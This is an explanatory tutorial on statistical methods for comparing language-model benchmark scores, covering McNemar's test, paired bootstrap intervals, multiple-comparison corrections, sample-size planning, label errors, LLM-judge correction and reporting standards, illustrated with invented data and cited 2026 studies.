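Two 95% "plus or minus" intervals are separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). The interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, which is smaller than that sum. So if the two intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, but requiring them to be separate misses many real differences. With independent scores and equal standard errors, this requirement gives a false alarm about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the rate is about 0.01%.

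Miller's fictional models Galleon and Dreadnought score 65.5% and 63.0% on the MATH benchmark, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their intervals overlap slightly, at about 64%, yet the paired interval for the difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by slightly wider margins on two other benchmarks, but those have fewer questions and both paired intervals include zero. Dreadnought therefore wins on more benchmarks, although only Galleon's lead on MATH is distinguishable from noise.

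The separate intervals also don't show which items each model got right. In all three rows below, A scores 44 of 60 and B scores 38 of 60, so the separate intervals are the same.

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | Paired interval | McNemar's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 0.03 to 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 33 | 11 | 5 | 11 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 22 | 22 | 16 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.42 |

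A model update can improve performance on many questions and worsen it on many others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two model families the same 2,000 questions ten times each. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. It did reliably better on 321 questions and reliably worse on 270, and in physics its losses exceeded its gains. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing better on 306 questions and worse on 254. Some of these changes are noise, since randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many as 299 apparent losses for Qwen.

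### McNemar's test and the permutation test

The last column of the table comes from a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If two models are equally accurate, each discordant item is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. With b items that only A got right and c that only B got right, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summing i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

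For 11 against 5, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 6,885/65,536 = 0.21. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin would be at least this lopsided about one time in five. The calculation excludes the 44 items on which the models did equally well.

In 1998, Thomas Dietterich recommended McNemar's test over a test of two independent proportions, according to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018). The exact version is conservative when there are few discordant items. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) therefore uses the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p value for A and B is 0.14. On average, the mid-p version's false-alarm rate is closer to 5% than the exact version's, but it can exceed 5%.

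A permutation test similarly assumes that the models are interchangeable, so their results on any item can be swapped. The evaluator repeatedly swaps them at random on each item and recomputes the difference. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. For right-or-wrong scores this is the same as McNemar's exact test, because swapping has no effect on the 44 tied items. Of the 65,536 ways to assign the other 16, 13,770 give a gap of six or more. The permutation test is more useful for partial credit, where McNemar's test does not apply. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers both tests and reports a bootstrap interval for the paired difference with each. This is good practice because a p-value alone does not show how large the difference might be.

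Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, reports a result similar to the invented one. He compared a language model with an automatic measure of how unusual a mathematical proof is. The measure agreed with human experts on 53 of 76 comparisons, and the language model agreed on 60. On 8 comparisons only the measure agreed with the experts, and on 15 only the language model did, which gives p = 0.21. Somani concluded that the sample did not establish a difference.

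### What a bootstrap p-value assumes

*Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) introduced the paired bootstrap to machine translation research. The standard translation metric, BLEU, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. It is not an average of sentence scores, so the usual formulas for the standard error of a mean do not apply. Koehn drew 1,000 resamples of the test sentences, scored both systems on each, and counted how often each system scored higher. If one scored higher on 95% of the resamples, he concluded that it was better with 95% statistical significance.

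He tested the method on systems translating Spanish and Danish into English, which scored 28.9 and 26.9 respectively on 30,000 sentences. On 65 of 100 test sets of 300 sentences, the method found the Spanish system better at the 95% level. The Spanish system had the higher raw score on 99 of the 100, so the method picked a winner much less often than a simple comparison of scores.

On the invented data, A wins about 92% of resamples, B wins 5% and the rest are ties, so A just misses Koehn's 95% threshold. That threshold is looser than a 95% interval because it corresponds to a one-sided test. If the two models are equal, an evaluator willing to declare either one the winner would do so about 10% of the time. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects email agents, uses a two-sided test. It takes the shares of resampled differences at or below zero and at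 or above zero, and doubles the smaller one, which gives p = 0.16 for A and B.

A p-value should describe what would happen if there were no true difference, but the resampled differences center on the observed one. Hall and Wilson (1991), in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, recommend resampling in a way that reflects the null hypothesis, even when the truth is far from it. One way is to subtract the observed difference from every resampled difference, so that they center on zero, and then find the fraction that are at least as far from zero as the observed difference. This also gives 0.16 on the invented data, because the resampled differences are spread almost symmetrically. The two versions can disagree when the differences are skewed.

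Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) made the same shift in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* by counting resamples in which the gain was more than twice the observed gain. On a small test, it matters whether this count includes ties, which are resamples with exactly twice the observed gain. For A and B, the count is about 5% of resamples without ties and 8% with them.

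Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues plotted p-values against gains for many pairs of systems. Pairs from the same research group, pairs from different groups and combined systems each formed their own curve. A blog post, *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc* (2012), objected that the curves only reflect the basic fact that any p-value comes from a cumulative distribution under the null hypothesis. That explains the shape of the curves but not why there are several. Readers at UFAL (2013), a linguistics institute in Prague, explained the separate curves with the covariance formula. Similar systems have more strongly correlated results, so the same gain is more significant between them. According to lecture slides from UMass (2018), a significant result may not transfer from one domain of text to another.

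Shifting the resampled values assumes that they would be spread the same way if the true difference were zero. This assumption fails when there are few discordant items. Suppose A and B differed on only four of the 60 items and A was right on all four. No resample could favor B, and only 1.6% would contain none of the four, so the percentile interval would exclude zero and the two-sided bootstrap p-value would be 0.03. McNemar's exact test gives 0.125, because four coin tosses come up all heads or all tails one time in eight. *Lost in the Request* uses McNemar's test for this reason on questions about a collection of emails. The median comparison there had 18 discordant items, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than ten.

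For right-or-wrong scores, the best combination is McNemar's test for the p-value and the paired bootstrap for the size of the difference, as long as more than a handful of items are discordant. With larger samples the methods nearly agree, but their results can still fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 sentence-completion questions. The large-sample version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, the exact version gave p = 0.054, and the paired bootstrap interval included zero.

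### Differences in kappa and directional accuracy

The paired bootstrap works for kappa unchanged. McNemar's test can't replace it, because the test compares how often two models are right, and a model can be right less often but have a higher kappa. On the skewed test with 100 items, the model got 90 right, and always answering A gets 93. Only the model is right on two items, and only the constant answer is right on five, so McNemar's test gives p = 0.45. Although the model is right less often, its kappa is 0.23 higher, with an interval of about −0.06 to 0.55, so neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in kappa is clear.

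Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, report both statistics. They asked language models to judge whether an answer contained a false claim, and compared the judgments with human labels. One prompt told the judge to flag anything that the reference answer did not support, and a second told it to flag only contradictions and factual errors. A third added more rules to the second. These are the results for GPT-5-mini judging 300 answers written by Llama 3:

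| Change of prompt | Kappa before | Kappa after | Difference | 95% interval | McNemar's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 0.530 | 0.756 | +0.226 | 0.127 to 0.328 | below 0.0001 |
| Second to third | 0.756 | 0.744 | −0.012 | −0.060 to 0.039 | 0.79 |

The first change clearly helped. Valjakka and colleagues report no evidence of a consistent benefit from the second, but say they have not established exact equivalence. The interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.04 in that setting.

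To compare two models on directional accuracy, the evaluator must apply the same label mapping to both before counting discordant items. The count of 11 against 5 is for the merged labels, and the five original labels could give a different split. McNemar's test doesn't apply to the score that covers only items where both the true label and the prediction are changes, because some items count for one model and not the other. The bootstrap still works if the evaluator again resamples before filtering.

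The always-"up" baseline can be treated as another model that answered the same items. It gets 32 right. Model A misses 5 of those 32 but gets 17 right that the baseline misses. The difference in accuracy is 0.20, with a paired interval of 0.05 to 0.35 and a McNemar p-value of 0.017. A beats the baseline, though possibly by only five percentage points.

The baseline's 0.533 is the share of "up" items, which is also an estimate from the same 60 items. Subtracting it from the ends of A's interval as if it were a fixed number gives 0.08 to 0.30, which is too narrow. The constant answer's kappa is 0, so the interval for the difference in kappa is A's own kappa interval, 0.37 to 0.72.

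### Step-by-step and direct answers on MMLU-Pro

In the paper that introduced MMLU-Pro, models scored higher when told to reason step by step than when told to answer directly. The gains ranged from 3.9 points for Llama 3 8B to 19.1 for GPT-4o, but the paper gave no intervals. Indeed ran a similar comparison with five models on the benchmark's 1,351 mathematics and 717 biology questions to find out whether the smaller gains were distinguishable from noise. Each model answered every question five times under each instruction. The bootstrap resampled questions, keeping all ten answers to a question together.

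The differences below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean that step-by-step answers did better.

| Model | Mathematics | 95% interval | Biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.3 | 39.3 to 45.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 to 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 5.7 to 9.5 | −17.4 | −19.9 to −14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7 | 23.6 to 29.7 | −0.6 | −2.9 to 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
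| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

Gemma clearly improved in mathematics, while Qwen 2.5's biology result could be a small gain or a small loss. Qwen 3's one-point loss in mathematics is small but clear. Its interval is 1.2 points wide, compared with 6.1 for Qwen 2.5 on the same questions, because Qwen 3's accuracy on each question was nearly the same under both instructions. The width of a paired interval depends on the number of items and on how much the difference between the two scores varies from item to item.

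A clear difference in scores can come from formatting failures. Indeed's code looked for a phrase such as "the answer is (C)" and marked a response wrong if it found none. On biology questions, 31% of Llama 3's step-by-step responses had no readable answer, against 2% of its direct ones. In most of the failures, the model acknowledged the task and wrote that it was ready for the question, which was already in the prompt. Among readable responses, accuracy was about 67% with step-by-step reasoning and 65% without, so the formatting failures could account for the whole 17-point loss. This comparison is rough, since the unreadable responses may have been to harder questions.

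The same check casts doubt on Qwen 3's loss in mathematics. Its step-by-step responses were readable 97.5% of the time and its direct ones 98.5%, a one-point gap that matches the gap in accuracy. The interval is correct for the score as Indeed defined it, but resampling can't show whether the model reasoned worse or only formatted its answers worse.

The scoring rule and the prompt can change scores by more than the differences being measured. The original MMLU-Pro code assigns a random answer when it cannot read a response, which would have added about three points to Llama 3's step-by-step score in biology. In a pilot on mathematics, Indeed's rewritten instructions raised accuracy by four to five points overall and by about 15 for Llama 3. Because Indeed changed the prompts, its results do not show whether the small gains in the original paper were real.

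### Many comparisons and picking a winner

Indeed's table has ten intervals. If there were no true differences between the models, each 95% interval would exclude zero about 5% of the time, and with ten independent intervals the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%. Indeed therefore calls the analysis exploratory. For firm conclusions, it would fix the number of runs beforehand and adjust the intervals.

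The simplest adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each interval becomes a 99.5% interval, which is about 43% wider under the normal approximation. Six of Indeed's ten intervals exclude zero, and by this approximation all six would still exclude it after the correction. That includes the interval for Qwen 3's one-point loss, which would end at about −0.1.

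Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Three comparisons with p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03 are all significant under Holm's method, but only the first is below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167.

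Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold, so a test based on random swaps needs enough swaps to produce p-values below it. *MuSeToM* (2026), which tests how models revise beliefs about what a character knows, compared human accuracy with that of 18 models on two tasks, 36 comparisons in all. It used 99,999 random swaps and computed each p-value as (b + 1)/100,000, where b is the number of swaps with a difference at least as large as the observed one. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 0.00001. With only 499 swaps it would be 0.002, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.05/36 = 0.0014, so no comparison could be significant.

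A leaderboard of ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and found four too small for the benchmark to resolve. He requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, because a test of the same size would detect a true gap that large 80% of the time. Some of the four may therefore pass an ordinary significance test, which requires only 1.96 standard errors.

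Picking the best of several models inflates the winner's score, just as picking the best of several label mappings does. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 0.70 and take the same 60-item test. If their results correlate as strongly as those of A and B, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.75 on average. Somani's language-model result was the best of four combinations of model and prompt, so its lead over his measure is probably inflated. This strengthens his case for not declaring a winner.

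The bootstrap can show how uncertain a ranking is if every model is scored on the same resamples. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) did this for five models by resampling the tasks in the test suite. The model with the best average ranked first in 52% of resamples, the runner-up in 42% and a third model in 6%. When BoolQ, a task made up of yes-or-no questions, was left out, the runner-up ranked first in 67% and the original leader in 27%. A team that needs an unbiased score for the model it has picked should test that model again on items it did not use to choose it.

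## Planning, checking and reporting an interval

An evaluator can estimate an interval's width before testing the model. The width depends on the number of items and the model's accuracy, so the evaluator has to guess the accuracy. Anglin tabulates the number of items needed for a 95% interval to extend no more than a chosen distance on either side of the score. These figures are for the bootstrap with one right and one wrong answer added.

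| True accuracy | ±10 points | ±7.5 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 140 | 320 | 1,282 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 107 | 243 | 978 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 62 | 138 | 547 |
| 0.95 | 23 | 38 | 78 | 297 |

The formula intervals need similar numbers of items. For an interval of ±5 points, Agresti-Coull needs 320 items at an accuracy of 0.70, 145 at 0.90 and 93 at 0.95.

Planning for the lowest plausible accuracy is safer. A team that expects 90% accuracy and collects 138 items will get an interval of about ±6.7 points if the model turns out to be 80% accurate.

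### Counting items in the right denominator

The numbers in the table count only the items that enter the score, which may be far fewer than the items in the test. Recall, for example, uses only the cases that are actually positive. If a quarter of the texts are positive and the expected recall is 0.90, getting 138 positives takes 138/0.25 = 552 texts. Anglin's example uses a 90% interval, which needs 99 positives and so 396 texts. The number of positives varies from sample to sample, so 552 texts will contain fewer than 138 positives about half the time. About 610 texts will contain enough nine times out of ten. Precision is harder to plan for, because its denominator is the number of texts that the model marks as positive.

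The same calculation applies to directional scores. In the invented data, five sixths of the items are real changes, and the model got the direction right on 80% of them. An interval of ±5 points around that score needs 243 changes, or about 292 items. Only one item in ten is a strong decrease, so measuring accuracy on strong decreases to within 5 points could take 3,200 items if the true rate is 0.70. Collecting extra strong decreases would take far fewer items, but the enriched test's overall accuracy and kappa would then apply to a mix of items that doesn't occur in practice.

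Kappa needs its own sample-size calculation. The large-sample standard error for the merged table was 0.698/√n, so an interval of ±0.10 takes about 190 items and one of ±0.05 takes about 750. For a metric with no standard-error formula, a planner can simulate the interval's width from pilot data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this for a measure of how well language models detect changes researchers make to the models' internal computation. The expected width was 2.92 units with 8 items, 1.24 with 32 and 0.46 with 256.

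### Planning for a decision

An interval narrow enough for one score may be too wide to choose between two. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested eight prompts on 120 customer support tickets with a small model, then repeatedly drew test sets of 20 tickets. Picking the prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets would have missed the best one 43% of the time. The paper's recommended intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of those draws. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out 97% of the time, and they also ruled out about two of the other seven prompts.

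Showing that two models are equally good takes even more items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that showing a compressed model scores within 2 points of the original takes 2,164 items on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, whose largest version has only 546. Across benchmarks, the median is 1,855 items for a margin of 2 points and 7,420 for a margin of 1. These figures are minimums because they assume that the two models really are equal, and any true difference raises the number.

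### Testing coverage on one's own case

Published coverage figures may not apply to an unusual label mix or a metric that nobody has simulated. An evaluator can test the method directly:

1. Write down a plausible confusion matrix as proportions, and compute the metric from it. This is the target quantity.
2. Draw 2,000 samples of the planned size from those proportions.
3. Build the interval for each sample exactly as for the real data.
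4. Count how many of the 2,000 intervals contain the target quantity.

With 2,000 simulated samples, the simulation error near 95% coverage is about half a percentage point. Estimated coverage between 94% and 96% is therefore no cause for concern, but 90% is a real shortfall.

The proportions can come from a pilot or from a guess at the model's performance. Anglin starts from precision, recall and the share of positive cases. With 10% positives and both precision and recall at 0.80, the confusion matrix has 8% true positives, 2% false negatives, 2% false positives and 88% true negatives. Because the matrix is a guess, the simulation is worth repeating with better and worse assumed performance. If the items come in groups, the simulation has to generate groups. Anglin gave each simulated person their own success rate, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and then generated that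 person's texts.

Plain accuracy is a good test of the code because the interval's coverage can be calculated exactly. With 60 items and a true accuracy of 44/60, the percentile interval contains the true accuracy whenever the model gets between 37 and 50 items right. This happens 95.9% of the time, so a simulation that gives 85% has a bug.

The check would catch a problem with the skewed test described earlier, which has 100 items and a kappa of 0.23. About 13% of such samples would contain no item that the model and the ground truth both label B, and their percentile intervals for kappa would miss the target. Coverage therefore can't exceed about 87%, however many resamples are used. With 300 items, only 0.2% of samples would contain no such item.

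An evaluator who already has a larger labeled set can check an interval method by drawing small tests from that set and treating the score on the full set as the truth. The support-ticket study did this for the difference between two prompts, using tests of 20 tickets. Percentile intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time, and BCa intervals contained it 82% of the time.

### Warning signs in a finished bootstrap

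Even without a simulation, the stored scores often show that something is wrong.

| Sign | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends are the same | Every resample gave the same score, often because the model made no errors | Wilson interval for a proportion, added pseudo-counts for F1 |
| Few distinct values among the stored scores | The score depends on a handful of items | More items, or a formula interval |
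| Some resamples are undefined | A label or subset is so rare that resamples miss it | Publish the share and the rule for handling them |
| One end is at 0 or 1, but the score isn't | Many resamples left out every error | Wilson interval or pseudo-counts |
| The ends move when the seed changes | Too few resamples, or an end on the border between two possible scores | More resamples, or the exact binomial calculation |

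A bootstrap interval can be too short even when none of these signs appear. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of word and order preferences in Google's Gemma 4 model, specifies BCa intervals, 9,999 resamples and seed 42, but it resampled only 13 word pairs. For roughly normal data, an interval from 13 pairs misses the target about 8% of the time instead of 5%, and BCa doesn't correct this.

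### Errors that resampling items cannot show

Every resample uses the same ground truth, prompt and model answers. A flaw in any of these affects all the resamples alike, so it doesn't widen the interval.

Wrong ground-truth labels are the most basic source of bias that a larger test doesn't remove. Suppose a model is right on 90% of two-label items, but 10% of the ground-truth labels are wrong at random. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Label errors can also raise a score, to 1.00 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes as the labelers.

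In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares results such as sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the winners of such tests from screenshots. The ground truth came from an agency's catalogue of past tests. When Dooskin rechecked 336 of the catalogue's declared winners using the published visitor counts, only 152 had won by a statistically significant margin, 148 had not, and 36 had no counts to check.

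| Ground truth | Tests | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared winners | 330 | 0.141 | 0.034 to 0.248 |
| Statistically significant winners only | 150 | 0.108 | −0.049 to 0.264 |

The first interval excludes zero, which shows that the model agrees with the catalogue slightly more often than expected by chance, but not that it can predict winners. The 148 labels are doubtful rather than wrong, because a page that won by a non-significant margin may still be the better one.

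Dooskin argues that the agency and the model share the same folk wisdom about web design, which would explain why agreement is higher when the doubtful labels are included. The two kappas are too close, and their intervals too wide, to establish that explanation. Dooskin also found that judges using different models or prompts agreed with one another at kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, but with the actual outcomes at only about 0.2, which supports the explanation better. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells a product that makes such predictions, so this largely negative result runs against its commercial interest.

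Label errors don't affect all models equally. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests whether models can spot made-up references in scientific papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger audited their labels and found that 27 references labeled as made up in the main test set were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. On these references, Sonnet would have gained 11 more correct answers than Opus under the old labels, about 1% of the 1,119 references in the set. The two models' F1 scores differ by only 0.3 points.

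The items may also come from the wrong population. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the roughly 510 real references in that set, which gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 45%. Nearly all of those 510 references were to papers from 2021 to 2023. On papers from 2024 and 2025 it flagged 75.9%, because many models treated unfamiliar papers as fake. In the A/B catalogue, the new version of the page won 76% of the tests, since agencies like to publicise their successes. Dooskin cites win rates of 10% to 20% for companies with mature testing programmes. A model that always picks the new version would do well on the catalogue but badly on those companies' tests.

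Test items seen in training raise a similar problem. On the newer papers, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged only 7.3% and 12.0% of real references, but their training data was among the most recent, so they may have remembered the papers. Kim and colleagues tested whether the models could name a paper's authors from its title. The result suggested that memory did not explain Opus's score, though they call the evidence preliminary. Resampling the references can't show whether a model remembered an item or worked it out, because a correct answer is scored the same either way.

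### Choices made after seeing the results

Choosing a label mapping after seeing the scores can inflate the score and change the conclusion. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether clinical models stop recommending a drug when a patient's genes indicate resistance. Its main analysis merged "consider" with "strongly recommend". When it counted only strong recommendations, the interval for o4-mini changed to include zero, and the interval for GPT-4o-mini changed to exclude it. The paper reports both versions, which is the right approach when two mappings are defensible.

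Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices can change a study's conclusions. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social science tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Even a researcher with no intent to mislead would reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses when using the best models tested.

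The scoring code is another such choice. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a science quiz, measured accuracy fell from between 0.71 and 0.90 to between 0.10 and 0.20. Their scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy. The original paired intervals all excluded zero, so they did not reveal the problem.

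### A model that changes between runs

An interval describes the model as it was when tested, and hosted models can change. Kim and colleagues ran their benchmark in May 2026 and reran two models in September. Opus 4.7's rate of wrongly flagged references rose from 7.2% to 15.4% on the same items, a net increase of about 42 references. The changes were too one-sided to be random variation between runs. The two models' F1 ranking also reversed, but the September gap between them was well within sampling error (p = 0.74).

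A model's answers can change between runs even when the model hasn't. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) resent 100 ranking requests unchanged after at least 24 hours and got the same ranking back 78 times. The paper first attributed the differences to overnight changes to the service. But when the requests were repeated five times within each of two days and five times across days, median agreement was about 80% in both cases. The differences were ordinary run-to-run noise, which repeated runs can measure.

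A model can undergo real changes even under a fixed version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one of its measures halved while a related one stayed the same, and it advises researchers to record collection dates as well as model names. A model can also become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that providers retired four of the eight model services it used within ten weeks, so nobody could rerun the study as published.

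### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a partial remedy for machine-made ground truth. A language model acting as judge scores every item, people score a random subset, and the subset shows how far the judge is off on average. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, give the estimate as

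estimate = (mean judge score on all items) + (mean of human score − judge score on the labeled items)

The variance also has two parts. If s²_error is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences on n labeled items, and s²_judge the variance of the judge's scores on N items, then

SE = √( s²_error/n + s²_judge/N )

Suppose people have labeled the 60 invented items, and a judge has scored those 60 and 1,000 new ones. On the 60, the judge accepts 6 answers that people marked wrong and rejects 2 that they marked right, so it counts 48 right answers instead of 44 and overrates the model by 4/60 = 0.067. On the 1,000 new items it marks 78% right, so the corrected estimate is 0.780 − 0.067 = 0.713. The standard error is 0.048, and the interval is 0.618 to 0.808. The 60 human labels alone gave 0.621 to 0.845, and it would take about 84 human labels to get an interval as narrow as the corrected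 one without the judge.

A newer version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. The effective number of human labels is then about

n_eff = n / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) )

where N now counts all the items, labeled or not, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the people's scores. In the example ρ² is 0.41 and n_eff is 98. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or prompt under comparison and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If those were two-way choices split evenly, ρ² would be only about 0.13.

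Using the judge's scores without correction is far riskier. Oosterhuis and colleagues scored a standard search method at 8.25 with human relevance labels and 12.93 with labels from a language model. A search system that ranked documents with the same kind of model scored 23.73 on the language-model labels, higher than the score of a perfect ranking.

An LLM judge's scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. For two-label data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports cases where uncorrected tests gave false positives about 37% of the time despite a kappa of 0.81. A judge can agree with people on most items and still favor one of two systems, for example because it prefers longer answers.

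The correction has conditions of its own:

- People must label a random subset of the items, and nobody may have tuned the judge on that subset.
- *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.
- Most versions also assume that earlier results don't affect which items people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).
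- If the judge and the people agree on all of, say, 30 items, the method assumes that the judge is perfect, which is the zero-width problem again.

Studies disagree about how much it helps to correct machine labels with human ones. Oosterhuis and colleagues reached 95% coverage with fewer than 20 labeled queries on one collection, where the ordinary bootstrap on human labels needed at least 40, but their intervals there were wider than the bootstrap's. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, against 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. Correction brought false positives down to the intended level but caused up to 60 percentage points more missed effects. That increase appears to be relative to uncorrected data, which detect more effects partly because they produce more false positives. Comparing with human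 labels alone is fairer, and by that comparison a good judge does help. None of these methods fixes errors in the human labels.

### What to report

Fewer than half of the psychology articles in Anglin's search reported uncertainty, and benchmark papers do so even less often. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which 16% reported any statistics. A reader needs the following details to interpret and reproduce an interval. The right-hand column gives an example for the invented data.

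| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Cohen's kappa on all questions of this kind, with five labels merged into three |
| Score and interval | 0.55, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.72 |
| Items and runs | 60 items, one run each |
| Resampling unit | The item, with its truth and prediction together |
| Method, resamples and seed | Percentile bootstrap, 10,000 resamples, seed 2026 |
| Invalid answers | Counted as wrong; none occurred |
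| Undefined resamples | Counted as 0; none occurred |
| Model and prompt | Exact version, dates of the run, full prompt |
| Choices fixed in advance | Label mapping, metric and interval method |

The target quantity matters most when the evaluator wants a score for one particular collection. For researchers who test a model on a sample of abstracts before letting it screen the rest, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends resampling without replacement, because the sample is part of the collection. With 300 of 1,200 abstracts labeled, the standard error for the whole collection is about 13% smaller than the usual formula gives. The paper also recommends publishing full confusion matrices and stating the rule for invalid answers.

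*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which compared three ways of handling a model's stored memories, reports the essentials in a few lines: the number of objects (172 for some comparisons and 86 for others), the number of resamples (10,000), and that the pairs were resampled jointly. Dooskin does the same and adds the seed. He also describes a step that readers could not otherwise know about. For scores on only the judge's confident predictions, he resamples all the tests and picks out the confident predictions again in each resample, so the interval reflects the variation in their number.

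*AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning by AI agents, uses the Wald interval, one of the two least accurate methods in Anglin's simulations. But it gives the formula and the number of items (307), so a reader can compute the Wilson interval from any of its scores.

Missing data files are harder to work around. *The Moving Target* (2026), which tracked how scores on trust benchmarks changed between model versions, stored only the total counts for each test. The paper acknowledges that nobody can run a paired analysis or resample the items, and that its intervals are probably too narrow because successive changes share a model version. Kim and colleagues released predictions for each reference for most of their tools, but only 3 of the 42 result files record when the run took place and which data it scored. Some files also wrongly report that the model answered every item.

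The best safeguard is a file with one row per item and run. Each row should hold the item's group, the ground truth, the model's raw response, the label extracted from that response and the date. A reader can then merge the labels differently, replace a faulty scorer, correct the ground truth and recompute every interval without calling the model again.
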